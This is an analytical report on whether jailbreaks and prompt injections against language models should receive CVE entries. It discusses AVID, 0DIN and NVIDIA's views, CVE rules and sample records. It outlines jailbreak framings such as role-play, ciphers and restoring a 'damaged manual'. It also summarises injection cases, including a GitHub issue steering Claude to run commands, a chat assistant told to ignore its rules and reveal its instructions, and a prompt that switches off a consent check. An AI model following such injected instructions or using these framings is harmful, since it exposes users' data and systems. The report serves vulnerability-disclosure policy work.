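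Reports vary in scope too, most clearly for jailbreaks. One garak probe uses versions of the DAN prompt, and AVID has a separate report on it for each of the six models. But AVID (2026) has only one report, R0067, for a jailbreak called "Technical Field Guide", although that report lists at least 14 affected models from six companies. If AVID had written one report per model, as it did for the garak probe, this jailbreak would have had at least 14.

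A single scan can also contain many failures. In the DAN scan of rnj-1-instruct, a model from Essential AI, AVID (2026) records 127 results and two automatic checks of each. The model failed the first check all 127 times and the second 82 times. AVID counts the whole scan as one report, the same as a single bad answer that someone typed into the form.

### Lists that number individual jailbreaks

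R0067 came from 0DIN, a programme started by Mozilla that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems. 0DIN publishes its own numbered list. Each entry covers one tactic, meaning one way of framing or disguising a request, and has an identifier called a case GUID. For example, 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Educational Research Document" Tactic* describes a single "guardrail jailbreak vulnerability" that affects several models and lists test scores for each one.

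A tactic is more specific than ATLAS's one technique for all jailbreaks and more general than a prompt. 0DIN sells its customers the full prompts and their variants, so one case can cover many prompts. It also groups tactics under broader techniques. Researchers who invent a new framing can therefore add a case without finding a new technique or a model that had previously resisted jailbreaks.

Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, numbers attacks on language models in a similar way. Its entry *Paper Submission Prompt Injection* covers instructions hidden in academic papers to influence AI systems that review them. The entry lists two models and describes hiding the text with white letters on a white background or with altered font tables. Both methods have the same number, although a filter that looked for white text would stop only the first. Promptfoo warns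 that its number is an internal research identifier, not an official CVE identifier.

Testers can use these lists to try each tactic on their own model, but the totals are less useful because they depend on how flaws are counted. Suppose ten jailbreak tactics all work on six models. AVID's practice for garak scans would produce 60 reports, while 0DIN's practice would produce 10 cases. If AVID then grouped the results by model and kind of harm, as it did with the BERT reports, it could have 6 vulnerabilities. If it treated failure to refuse rephrased requests as a single recurring failure mode, it would have 1.

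### Reporting flaws beyond security

A registry depends on people reporting failures, and the usual security procedures do not cover many AI failures. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw tells the supplier privately and allows time for a repair before making the flaw public. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a similar process for AI that would also cover failures such as bias.

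It is hard to decide what counts as a flaw when nobody has broken into anything. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed extending model cards, the documents in which developers describe what a model is for and how well it performs, so that a person reporting a flaw could compare the model's behaviour with what its developer had said. If the developer rejected the report, an independent panel could settle the dispute. This gives outsiders a fairer hearing, but it also makes the number of flaws depend on what developers write. A developer who promises little could have fewer flaws than one who promises more, even if their models behave in the same way.

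*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a standard report form for general-purpose AI. The person reporting a flaw names the affected system and its version, describes the flaw, and gives enough context for someone else to reproduce it. They also state what policy the behaviour violated, how severe and how common the flaw is, and whom it affects. Longpre and colleagues wanted AI companies to accept such reports on a broad range of flaws and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules.

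The form resembles AVID's lower level because each completed form documents something a person observed. Its question about how common a flaw is would help with a weakness in AVID's qualitative reports, where one strange answer can look as important as a failure that happens every time.

Longpre and colleagues paid particular attention to flaws that several companies' models share, and gave jailbreaks as an example. A jailbreak that a researcher finds in one company's chatbot may also work on its competitors', but reporting it only to the first company leaves the others exposed. They therefore proposed a central body to pass reports on to everyone affected. That body could then send one researcher's discovery to six companies, each of which would have to make its own repair.

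### Who decides which reports belong together

A two-level registry lets people postpone deciding what counts as one flaw, but someone has to decide before the upper level is useful. CVE has rules for doubtful cases and procedures for merging and splitting entries. AVID defines a vulnerability only as a recurring failure mode, without specifying how similar two failures must be to count as the same vulnerability. One careful reviewer could group the ten tactics above into six vulnerabilities and another could group them into one, without either breaking a rule.

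Grouping reports into vulnerabilities is also slower than producing them. AVID relies on volunteers, and software can produce 88 reports on a model without anyone reading them. To group those reports, a reviewer would have to check what each probe tested, whether the model had really failed, and whether an earlier report described the same failure. Automating more of the reporting adds to this work.

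AVID's decision to stop adding vulnerabilities is reasonable given how uneven its founders' early categories were. If the field later agrees on a definition, reviewers could regroup the detailed reports without repeating the tests. For now, a developer who looks up OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b finds 88 separate garak reports and no entry that brings them together.

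## Whether a jailbreak can be a CVE entry

AVID's volunteers can accept a report about a jailbreak and decide later how to group it, but a CNA must either assign a CVE ID or refuse the request. The CVE Program's rules do not mention jailbreaks, so people on both sides of the question of whether one qualifies argue from the program's definition of a vulnerability, its general rules and the purpose of the list.

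### NVIDIA's case against IDs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most detailed case against giving jailbreaks CVE entries. NVIDIA sells the chips that many AI models run on and software to run them. The paper describes a model as a mathematical system stored in a file, which does nothing until a framework, the software that loads and runs models, gives it an input. The model then calculates an output from that input and its weights. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot, the model calculates its answer just as it would for any other message. NVIDIA concludes that the failure belongs to the application, which didn't detect the hostile message or limit its effects.

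NVIDIA compares this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker who cannot see the data directly infers it from how an application responds to a series of queries. The database works as intended, and the flaw is in the application that let the attacker's text into the queries, so any CVE ID should go to the application.

NVIDIA proposes that before a model is assigned an ID, people ask whether it failed at inference in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to jailbreak it, copy it or extract its training data, so an ID would only identify a class of attack that works on all models. An entry for a model that can be jailbroken would not give administrators a fix to install, as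 the record for FortiClient EMS does.

NVIDIA does accept CVE IDs for flaws in frameworks. Some model files use pickle, a format that can run hidden code when a program opens the file. Converting the file to a safer format removes the danger without changing the model, so NVIDIA would assign any ID to the framework. Keller mentions in *No CVE, no problem?*, an article for the security company Zafran, that flaws in NVIDIA's own Triton Inference Server received ordinary CVE entries and patches.

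NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. An attacker can add malicious samples to the training data so that, for example, an image classifier mislabels any picture containing a hidden trigger. The fault is reproducible and specific to one set of weights, so people could use an ID to identify the file to avoid. Even for these models, NVIDIA often prefers checks on where the data and models came from. Rule 4.1.8 of the CVE Program allows the same exception, since CNAs may treat a product modified to become malicious as a vulnerability.

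The SQL comparison is the weakest part of this argument. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, whereas a database's makers do not promise that it will refuse harmful queries. Ordinary flawed programs also run as written. A buffer overflow occurs when a processor executes the code it was given, and it is still a flaw because the programmer wanted something else. NVIDIA's question about whether an ID would help anyone is harder, because the answer depends on whether a developer can repair one model's response to one jailbreak.

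### The working group's unpublished playbook

The CVE Program has had an AI Working Group since August 2024, according to Keller. In January 2025 the group was drafting a document on when AI-related flaws should get IDs, which the CVE Board would review before advising CNAs (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). Board members wanted to explain the reasoning publicly first, so that the formal guidance would not surprise anyone. A draft was circulating by late May (CVE Program, 2025). The group then worked on a "playbook" for triaging requests and assigning IDs, and expected a first draft by 7 July (CVE Program, other minutes, 2025).

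The group presented its draft to the Board on 1 October 2025. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the draft guides organisations that release products containing AI on issues such as prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Board members asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses or exploits, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

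No public version of the playbook appears to exist. The rules that took effect in August 2026 list six other documents that CNAs may need to consult, but not the playbook. Later in October 2025, the CVE Program noted that AI-related vulnerabilities were among the topics that needed deeper coverage at its next workshop for CNAs. Its July 2026 forum was about finding flaws with AI and did not provide that coverage.

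The group's statement is weaker than NVIDIA's position. If most issues arise in applications, some may still arise in models, and the minutes do not mention jailbreaks. O'Lincoln similarly said in a conference talk that most exploitable AI flaws are in the system around the model, according to a summary in Conference Intel's *Models and Systems*. This helps testers decide where to look, but it does not establish where a particular flaw is.

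Keller reports more specifically that the group's early conclusions suggested a prompt injection that only gets past a detector should generally not receive an ID, while one that produces a familiar security weakness, such as exposure of personal data, could. This account is second-hand and concerns prompt injection, but it comes closer than the minutes to an official view of jailbreaks. It also implies that an ID would depend on the result of the attack. The same text could receive one if it makes a shop's assistant reveal customers' addresses, but not if it makes a chatbot describe a forbidden recipe.

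### The case for numbering model flaws

Supporters of giving jailbreaks CVE IDs can start with rule 4.2.3, which forbids CNAs to base a decision solely on the type of technology. The CVE Program added this requirement in version 4.0 of its rules, in May 2024. The notes of a workshop held that October (CVE Program, 2024) sum it up as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!", and *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (CVE Program, 2024) lists it among the main changes.

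The definition of a vulnerability also helps their case. Besides weaknesses in a product that violate a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which is how NVIDIA paraphrases it, the definition covers "behaviors" that allow someone to violate an implicit security policy. "Behaviors" is a natural word for what a model does, and training a model to refuse to write malicious software is evidence that the developer has an implicit policy.

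Under rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign CVE IDs whether or not a fix is available, although NVIDIA describes the IDs as being for "discrete, fixable weaknesses". Whether flaws can be fixed separately matters only when a CNA decides how many vulnerabilities there are.

Finally, a CNA that has made a reasonable effort and still cannot reach a clear decision should assign an ID (4.4.3), so that people can identify and discuss what the CVE Program calls a "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus about such an issue develops, the Program must consider whether to update its rules (4.4.4). Assigning an ID to a jailbreak would therefore serve CVE's original purpose of giving researchers and suppliers a shared name while they worked out how to classify it, without committing anyone to the view that jailbreaks are vulnerabilities in the full sense.

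There is a practical need for such names. Keller describes findings about AI scattered across blogs, code repositories and companies' own advisories, with different labels for the same problem. Security teams then struggle to remove duplicates, and scanning tools lack clear targets. Mann and Christey found similar confusion among databases of ordinary flaws in 1999. Much of the industry already treats jailbreaks as security flaws in other respects. Bugcrowd's *Defining and prioritizing AI vulnerabilities for security testing* describes a scheme for sorting outside researchers' reports, which puts jailbreaking under prompt injection, at priority level P1.

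Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for integrating new standards for AI vulnerabilities into established systems such as the CVE Program. The security company published it on 15 January 2026, according to Rootshell's *Modernizing Vulnerability Sharing for AI Threats* (2026). StackAware's podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* reports that CISA had earlier told AI engineers to use something like the CVE system for flaws in models, and disagrees with that advice.

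These proposals support changing the CVE system more than they support the claim that a jailbreak already qualifies for an entry. Palo Alto Networks wants to integrate new standards, and "something like" CVE could mean a separate list. Rootshell writes that nobody designed the traditional CVE ecosystem to describe attacks on how a model reasons. The argument that jailbreaks already qualify rests mainly on the CVE Program's wording.

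Rule 4.2.3 applies only to decisions based solely on the type of technology, and NVIDIA gives other reasons, such as that administrators can do nothing useful. Rule 4.4.3 resolves doubt in favour of an ID, but it applies only when a CNA cannot decide, so it does not cover a CNA that confidently classes a jailbreak as the bypass of an imperfect defence.

StackAware objects that CVE entries already create a lot of noise and that AI systems are non-deterministic, so the same input can give different results. Noise is a problem for people who treat the list as a set of tasks, but less of a problem for people who use it as a set of names. Non-deterministic behavior makes a report harder to check, but CNAs already assign CVE IDs to race conditions, flaws that an attacker can exploit only when two events happen in a certain order, which may take thousands of attempts. A report on a jailbreak could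 state how often it worked.

### Is a refusal policy a security policy?

Almost everyone would accept that a jailbreak can violate a developer's policy, but people disagree about whether that policy concerns security. The CVE Program limits its list to "technical, cybersecurity Vulnerabilities", and under rule 4.1.2 CNAs should not count behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. The rule's examples of security impact are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and any other violation of security policy. The last example can't settle whether a jailbreak qualifies without an independent account of which policies are security policies.

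Refusals have different purposes, and the case for an ID varies with them:

| What a user gets the model to do | Main victim | Is the broken policy a security policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal another customer's address | The customer | Yes, because it protects confidential data |
| Write working malicious software | Owners of other computers | Arguably, because it protects computer security, though not the model's own |
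| Explain how to make a poison | People who might be poisoned | Doubtful, because the harm has nothing to do with computers |
| Tell an obscene joke | Perhaps nobody | No, because it is a rule about taste |

The second row is the hardest. A supporter of IDs could say that the user gained access to an ability the developer had locked, like unlocking a paid feature in a program. An opponent could reply that the user was allowed to send messages to the model and received only a message in return, without gaining access to anyone's account or files.

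In an ordinary jailbreak, the user's message changes neither the weights nor the model that other people use. A supporter might also argue that the jailbreak harmed the model's integrity because the model no longer behaved as its developer intended, but that is too broad a use of the word.

If a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree (4.1.1). So if a developer announced that it treated certain jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, CNAs would have good reason to assign them CVE IDs, even if other developers treated the same jailbreaks as content moderation failures. The number of CVE entries would then depend on suppliers' policies as well as on how their models behave.

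The CVE Program could settle whether a jailbreak can be a CVE entry by defining "security policy" in its glossary. A decision on a disputed record would also help if the jailbreak produced only text and gave no one access to data or systems. A decision on a case involving leaked addresses would not settle whether a text-only jailbreak qualifies, because both sides already agree about confidential data.

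### Is the model the product?

Every CVE record must name a product. A company that releases model weights for download normally gives them a name and a version, so its model could meet this requirement. NVIDIA objects that a file of weights cannot do anything alone, but CNAs regularly assign CVE IDs to software libraries, which are collections of code that also do nothing until another program loads them.

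NVIDIA's own exception also weakens the objection. It would consider an ID for a poisoned model because the weights are "a discrete, trackable artifact", but that is equally true of unpoisoned weights. NVIDIA must therefore rely on the difference between a fault planted by an attacker and a behaviour that arose from ordinary training. That distinction has little support in conventional software, where most vulnerabilities are accidental.

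For a chatbot that runs only on its supplier's computers, the CNA can name the whole service as the product. The record need not specify whether the model, the filters or the website failed, because the supplier is responsible for all three. The CNA can give dates instead of version numbers and add the tag that the CVE Program requires for products that exist only as hosted services.

The choice matters most for weights that people download. If someone runs a model on their own computer with a general-purpose framework and jailbreaks it, there may be no other application involved, and the framework's makers never promised to filter requests. NVIDIA's approach would then leave the CNA with no product to assign the ID to. NVIDIA could accept this result by arguing that a person who controls the weights can do as they like with them. The CVE Program has a similar rule for settings, under which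 CNAs should not treat well-documented or commonly understood changes by an authorized user as vulnerabilities (4.1.3.5). By analogy, a user who retrains downloaded weights until the model stops refusing has modified their own copy, not found a flaw in it. The analogy is less convincing for a user who only types a message, because they have modified nothing.

A statement from the CVE Program on whether model weights can be a product would settle the question. A CVE record would also settle it if the record named only a set of weights, concerned ordinary training rather than poisoning, and survived a formal dispute. An undisputed record would be weaker evidence, because it might show only that nobody had objected.

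### Can one jailbreak be fixed without fixing the others?

Whether a jailbreak is independently fixable depends on the type of repair. If a filter that blocks one exact sentence counts as a repair, every jailbreak text is independently fixable, and 400 texts would be 400 vulnerabilities. But an attacker could get past such a filter by changing a word, just as an attacker could use a seventh search field in Shopfront if its developers checked only the first six.

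Retraining is a better test, because it changes how the model responds to a range of inputs. Suppose a developer tries three methods on an invented model, each with the same 100 forbidden requests. One asks the model to play a character without rules, another puts the request in a story, and the third writes it in a cipher. The developer then trains one copy of the model to resist role-play and another to resist the cipher. The table gives the number of requests that each version answers:

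| Method | Original model | Copy trained against role-play | Copy trained against the cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60 | 3 | 59 |
| Story | 55 | 12 | 54 |
| Cipher | 40 | 39 | 2 |

The cipher is clearly separate, because training against it hardly affects the other methods and training against role-play hardly affects the cipher. Role-play and the story are harder to separate, because training against role-play also prevents 43 of the 55 successes with the story. A CNA could call them one vulnerability and treat the remaining 12 as the result of an incomplete fix (4.2.8), or it could treat those 12 as proof that the story method exploits something else. The developer could learn more by training a third copy against the story and checking whether role-play still worked. A CNA that remained uncertain should assign one ID to the pair (4.2.12), which would make two IDs in all.

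Real experiments of this kind would settle much of the factual disagreement if they tested each repair against every other method. They would still need a threshold for what counts as a fix, because a software repair normally removes a flaw completely, whereas retraining may only make a jailbreak succeed less often. The CVE Program has not specified how large a reduction is enough.

Anthropic's filter against the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards supports both sides. If its reported success rate is right, developers can sometimes fix a single jailbreak method very reliably. But the fix was a filter, which is consistent with NVIDIA's view that fixes belong in the software around a model. The success rate also does not show how the filter affected other methods, so it cannot establish that this one was separate from them.

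### Is a safeguard an "inherently imperfect" defence?

The CVE Program has long advised against counting a virus that an antivirus program misses as a vulnerability in that program. Otherwise, the supplier would need a new CVE ID whenever a criminal altered a few lines of code. The CVE Program changed the wording of this advice in August 2026.

In version 4.1.0 of its rules, in force from May 2025, the CVE Program advised CNAs not to count "detection bypass attacks" (rule 4.1.7). Its example of an exception was a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". In version 4.2.0, the CVE Program renumbered the rule as 4.1.6 and extended it to "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques". An exploit mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. For instance, operating systems load programs at unpredictable places in memory,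 so an attacker has to guess where things are.

The examples of exceptions also changed, and are now a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and a specific vulnerability in an implementation of the technique. The Program's revision history describes all these changes as a clarification, but the old example depended on what the supplier had claimed, while the new ones depend on how well the defence works and whether it was implemented correctly.

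Neither version mentions safeguards on AI models. The table applies both to four invented cases, and its verdicts are an interpretation of the rules, not decisions by the CVE Program:

| Case | Rule 4.1.7 of version 4.1.0 | Rule 4.1.6 of version 4.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A new phrasing gets past a filter that the supplier says will reduce harmful output | No ID, since the supplier did not claim to detect that phrasing | No ID, since filters of this kind are imperfect |
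| The supplier claims to block requests written in Morse code, and one gets through | ID | Unclear, since a false claim is no longer the example |
| The filter reads only the first 4,000 characters, and the request comes later | Probably no ID, unless the supplier claimed to check the whole message | ID, since the implementation has a specific flaw |
| One template gets past the safeguards for almost any harmful request | No ID, unless the supplier claimed to detect that template | Possibly an ID, if the result shows that the safeguard is fundamentally ineffective |

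The lists of exceptions are only examples, so a CNA could still take a false claim into account in the Morse code case. But suppliers now have less reason to avoid specific promises. Under the old wording, a developer that described exactly what its filter detected was more likely to have CVE IDs assigned to its product than one that made vague claims about safety.

The new wording favours IDs for bugs in the software around a model. The 4,000-character limit, for example, is an ordinary programming mistake that a developer can fix in a new release. The wording usually weighs against IDs for jailbreaks that succeed through clever phrasing, because people expect defences against them to be imperfect.

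Supporters of IDs could reply that refusal training is not a mitigation. A mitigation protects against the exploitation of some other flaw, but a model's ability to explain chemistry is not a flaw. Refusal is the only barrier between the user and the forbidden answer, which makes it more like a password check, and a way around a password check is certainly a vulnerability. This is a good argument against the word "mitigation" but a weaker one against "detection", since a model has to detect that a request is harmful in order to refuse it, and phrasing that prevents this looks much like a virus that an antivirus program misses.

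They could also question whether the imperfection is inherent. Programmers know how to write a correct password check, but no one knows how to train a model that refuses every harmful request however a user phrases it. That could change, and rule 4.1.13 lets CNAs treat technical and social changes as creating new vulnerabilities, as when faster computers made old encryption methods insecure. Under rule 4.1.5, an attack that merely floods a server with requests should not count as a vulnerability, but a product's failure to include common defences against flooding may. By the same reasoning, if developers found a reliable defence against a type of jailbreak, a model released without it could count as vulnerable.

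The supplier's claims do matter under rule 4.1.4, under which CNAs should not normally count physical attacks, such as taking a device apart, unless a specific security feature, supported claim or policy defends the product against them. A device that deletes its data after several failed logins would have a vulnerability if an attacker could prevent the deletion. Refusal training is also a specific feature with a stated purpose, so a supporter of counting jailbreaks could ask why bypassing it should count for less. The likely answer is that the CVE Board put detection and mitigation under a separate rule because they fail so often.

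On balance, rule 4.1.6 is the strongest obstacle to an ID for an ordinary jailbreak that produces only text. The rule describes such cases fairly well, but it is a recommendation, so a CNA may depart from it. The CVE Program could remove most of the doubt by adding an AI example to the rule or publishing the playbook. To apply the exception for ineffective techniques, CNAs would also need to know how often a safeguard fails and decide what failure rate is too high. The tests behind claims of universal jailbreaks measure failure rates, but their thresholds vary.

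### The supplier's first decision

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign an ID. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak and the supplier declines to assign an ID or does not reply within 72 hours, a Root, which is an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign the ID. If the jailbreak is still private and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the dispute procedure.

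An AI developer that is a CNA can therefore make the first decision about jailbreaks of its own models. More developers may soon be able to do this. In April 2026 a CISA official called for AI companies to be more closely involved in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). These companies know their models best but also have a commercial reason to prefer few entries. If a developer refuses to create an entry, a Root can correct the decision only if someone pursues the case.

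Suppliers may also disagree on whether the same jailbreak can be a CVE entry. Roots may add guidance for the CNAs they oversee, as long as it does not conflict with the main rules. If all the large AI developers had the same Root, that Root could set one jailbreak policy for them without waiting for the Board to change the rules for everyone.

### One jailbreak, four models

Suppose a researcher discovers a new jailbreak. The user pastes in a damaged technical manual and asks the model to restore the missing passages, which would contain forbidden instructions. The researcher has English and French versions of the manual, and both work on four invented models. One company made Alder, and a second made Alder Clinic by training Alder's weights further on medical texts. Two other companies trained Birch and Cedar independently.

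A CNA that applies rule 4.1.6 strictly will assign no IDs. Under this reading, the models' refusal training is an imperfect defence, and the manual's success in getting past it is not a vulnerability.

Another CNA might decide that the jailbreak is a vulnerability, perhaps because one of the suppliers says so. It would first consider whether the English and French versions need separate IDs. If it cannot tell whether a developer could fix the English version without fixing the French one, it should use a single ID for both (4.2.12).

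The number of IDs for the four models depends on whether they share code (4.2.13). Birch and Cedar share no weights with each other or with Alder, so each should get its own ID. Alder Clinic's weights came from further training of Alder's. If weights count as code and the further training left the relevant behaviour intact, the CNA must give Alder and Alder Clinic a single ID, making three in total. If weights do not count as code, or the CNA is unsure whether the vulnerable part survived the further training, the two models should get separate IDs, making four.

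The CNA could assign one ID to all the models only under rule 4.2.14, which covers products that follow another product's specification. It could argue that all four companies followed the same general method of refusal training and that nobody knows a secure way to follow it. This is the least natural reading, because a training method leaves each company many choices and may not be a product's specification. If the manual failed on a fifth model trained by the same method, that would be good evidence that a secure way existed, and each vulnerable model would need its own ID.

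NVIDIA's approach leads to a different count. Suppose that 30 companies have built chatbots on Alder, and that the manual works on 20 of them and the other ten filter it out. If the fault lies in applications that fail to detect hostile input, the ten successful filters suggest that Alder can be used securely. The CNA must then assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation, or 20 IDs for Alder alone. NVIDIA wants to keep noise out of the list, but moving the flaw from the model to its applications could produce many more entries, unless rule 4.1.6 excluded them as well.

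| Reading | Rule | CVE IDs |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak bypasses an inherently imperfect defence | 4.1.6 | 0 |
| The models follow one training method that has no secure version | 4.2.14 | 1 |
| Weights are code, and Alder Clinic shares Alder's | 4.2.13 | 3 |
| Weights are not code, or the CNA is uncertain what the models share | 4.2.13 | 4 |
| The fault is in applications that could have used Alder securely | 4.2.14 | 20 for Alder's applications |

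Better evidence could rule out some of these answers. The companies could disclose which models they built from others' weights, and testers could check whether a repair to Alder also worked when Alder Clinic's developers copied it. Tests of the ten successful filters could show whether they stopped the method in general or only the researcher's two manuals. If they stopped only those manuals, the claim that Alder can be used securely would be much weaker. But no test could establish whether weights are "vulnerable code" under rule 4.2.13, because the CVE Program wrote that phrase for programs and would have to decide whether to extend it to weights.

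## What the CVE records on AI contain

The damaged-manual jailbreak could receive no CVE ID or more than 20, depending on how a CNA reads the rules. In practice, most existing CVE records on AI describe ordinary flaws in the software that people use to build and run models.

### Sorting 128,000 records

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, divided about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories. "AI supply chain" covers traditional vulnerabilities in software for building and running AI, such as a buffer overflow in a machine-learning library. "Adversarial AI" covers flaws that involve attacks on the AI itself, and everything else is "non-AI". Applying his percentages to the 128,000 gives these approximate numbers:

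| Category | Share | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |

Maugeri used AI agents to sort the records in an "actor-critic" arrangement, in which one agent proposes a category and another criticizes the proposal. The system then matched the adversarial records to a 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Maugeri found that efforts to disclose adversarial flaws dated only from 2024, and that some kinds of attack in the taxonomy had few records. He concluded that current disclosure practices capture these threats poorly, and called for more research on the neglected kinds and more detailed reports. The records may also be few because some of these attacks seldom meet CVE's definition of a vulnerability, in which case more research would not add many.

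A critic can catch careless classifications, but two agents can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not measure accuracy. Even a small error rate matters because AI records are rare. If the system recognized all 670 adversarial records but also put 0.5% of the non-AI records in that category, it would add about 630 wrong records and nearly double the total. To estimate the error rate, people would have to label a random sample themselves, including many records that the system had classified as non-AI.

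Some records are hard to classify. In its one-sentence description of CVE-2026-70331, Microsoft says that an attacker could use badly neutralized language-model input in the browser Edge for iOS to perform "spoofing", or passing off something false as genuine. It doesn't say what the attacker would fake. CVE-2026-44717 has a clearer description but could fit either AI category. It concerns MCP Calculate Server, a program that does arithmetic for AI agents by passing expressions to eval, the same mistake as in the earlier example of a web calculator. GitHub's title for the record mentions prompt injection, but the program would run an attacker's code whether or not a language model had passed it on. Both records are newer than Maugeri's study, but older ones could pose the same problems.

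Counts from an automated classification also depend on how each CNA decides what is one vulnerability. If one CNA assigns a single ID to three similar flaws and another assigns an ID to each, the second adds three times as much to the total.

### Records labelled CWE-1427

The CWE labels that CNAs choose give a narrower count. On 15 October 2026, GCVE's copy of MITRE's entry for CWE-1427, the weakness behind prompt injection, listed 19 CVE records. By 17 November, CIRCL's copy listed 29. Even if all 29 dated from 2026, they would make up about 0.03% of that year's records.

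This does not mean that prompt injection is rare, because CNAs have had the label only since November 2024 and can still choose a broader one, such as command injection. The total also depends heavily on a few organisations. VulnCheck assigned six of the IDs in a sample of 18 of the records. The sample also includes the flaw in Johnson Controls' software that appears to have received the label by mistake.

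These are ten of the 18:

| CVE ID | Affected product | What an attacker could do | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-126767 | REMS, monitoring software with a chat assistant | Read the assistant's hidden instructions | None named |
| CVE-2026-123653 | DeepSeek-Reasonix, an AI agent | Put instructions into the agent's prompt | 2.53.0 |
| CVE-2026-123498 | Vikunja's veans, which gives coding agents information about projects | Make an agent change a developer's files or run commands | 2.7.1 |
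| CVE-2026-96893 | GitLab, software for managing code | Cause commands to run under another user's name | 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2 |
| CVE-2026-77931 | MoviePilot, a program for managing films | Run commands on the host computer | None named |
| CVE-2026-75130 | Context7, which supplies documentation to coding agents | Steal credentials and delete files | None named |
| CVE-2026-70331 | Microsoft Edge | Perform spoofing | 150.0.4078.50 |
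| CVE-2026-44717 | MCP Calculate Server | Run code | 0.1.1 |
| CVE-2026-44246 | nnU-Net, a framework for analysing images | Influence an agent that handles the project's bug reports | 2.4.1 |
| CVE-2026-21832 | HCL AION, business software | Insert web-page code into the output that users see | None named |

No record in the sample lists a model as the affected product. DeepSeek-Reasonix is a program by a different developer from that of the DeepSeek models, despite the similar name, and VulDB, the CNA, located the flaw in a single function. Twelve of the 18 records identify a version without the flaw, so people can use them much as they would the record for FortiClient EMS.

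The nnU-Net record is an example of how CNAs choose which product to list. When someone reported a problem with nnU-Net on GitHub, an automated process pasted the report into a prompt for Claude, Anthropic's model, which could run commands and comment on the report. Anyone with a GitHub account could write a report containing instructions for the model. GitHub assigned the CVE ID to nnU-Net, whose developers had built the process and fixed it in version 2.4.1. Claude was the model that followed the attacker's instructions, but the record does not list it as an affected product.

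### Why two flaws received two IDs

CNAs do not normally explain their counting in the records, but the version numbers and descriptions often make the reason fairly clear.

Amazon's Strands Agents Tools is a collection of functions that developers can give to AI agents. One function runs Python code, but first asks a person for consent. An attacker could write a prompt that made the agent call this function through another one, with a setting that turned off the consent request. The attacker's code would then run on the agent's host computer. Amazon assigned this flaw the number CVE-2026-78379 and fixed it in version 0.8.5.

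Another function in the collection lets an agent read its host's settings, which can include passwords and keys for other services. The function normally hides these secrets, but a prompt could make it show them. Amazon numbered this flaw CVE-2026-115415, fixed it in version 0.8.6, and told users to replace any credentials that might have leaked.

Both flaws let a prompt switch off a protection, and both have the label CWE-1427. But a customer who installed version 0.8.5 was safe from the first and still exposed to the second, which is good evidence that the flaws are independently fixable. Attackers could word the prompt for either flaw in many ways, and Amazon did not count the wordings separately.

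Like refusal training, the two protections were meant to stop an agent from doing something harmful. But asking for consent and hiding passwords can be done in ordinary code, which Amazon could repair without predicting every sentence an attacker might use. The rule against counting bypasses of "inherently imperfect" defences therefore does not clearly apply.

Two flaws in Eclipse Theia, a program for writing code, have separate CVE records, although Theia's developers fixed both in version 1.71.0. Theia's AI agent read the names of files and folders in a project as part of its prompt, so an attacker could hide instructions in a name (CVE-2026-44688). Theia also automatically loaded certain template files from the project, which could replace the agent's own instructions (CVE-2026-46580). The same person found both flaws, and the Eclipse Foundation published the two records about four minutes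 apart, with the same two CWE labels.

Under CVE's 2005 rules, these flaws would probably have shared an ID, since they were of the same type and affected the same versions. They now have separate IDs because the developers could have fixed either one without fixing the other, for example by no longer loading the templates but still letting the agent treat file names as instructions. One prompt injection problem in one release can therefore produce two CVE entries, even though an attacker could use either flaw to steal data or run commands.

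VulnCheck grouped flaws more broadly in CVE-2026-114107, a record for Vibe-Trading, an AI agent for financial trading. Two of the agent's tools passed commands from the model to the operating system without requiring approval or limiting which commands the model could run. VulnCheck assigned one ID, although a developer could perhaps add an approval step to one tool and not the other, which would make the flaws independently fixable. One ID was the natural choice if both tools could use a single approval step, and the rule for uncertain cases would have led to the same result.

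### The records closest to a jailbreak

The REMS record is the closest in the sample to a text-only jailbreak. A logged-in user could tell the monitoring software's assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. The user received only text and did not gain access to anyone else's account. VulnCheck still assigned a CVE ID and gave the flaw a medium severity score of 5.3 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0.

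The likely reason is that the hidden instructions were confidential, and an attacker could use them to write better prompt injections. This supports Keller's account of the CVE working group's early view that whether a flaw gets an ID depends on what the attack achieves.

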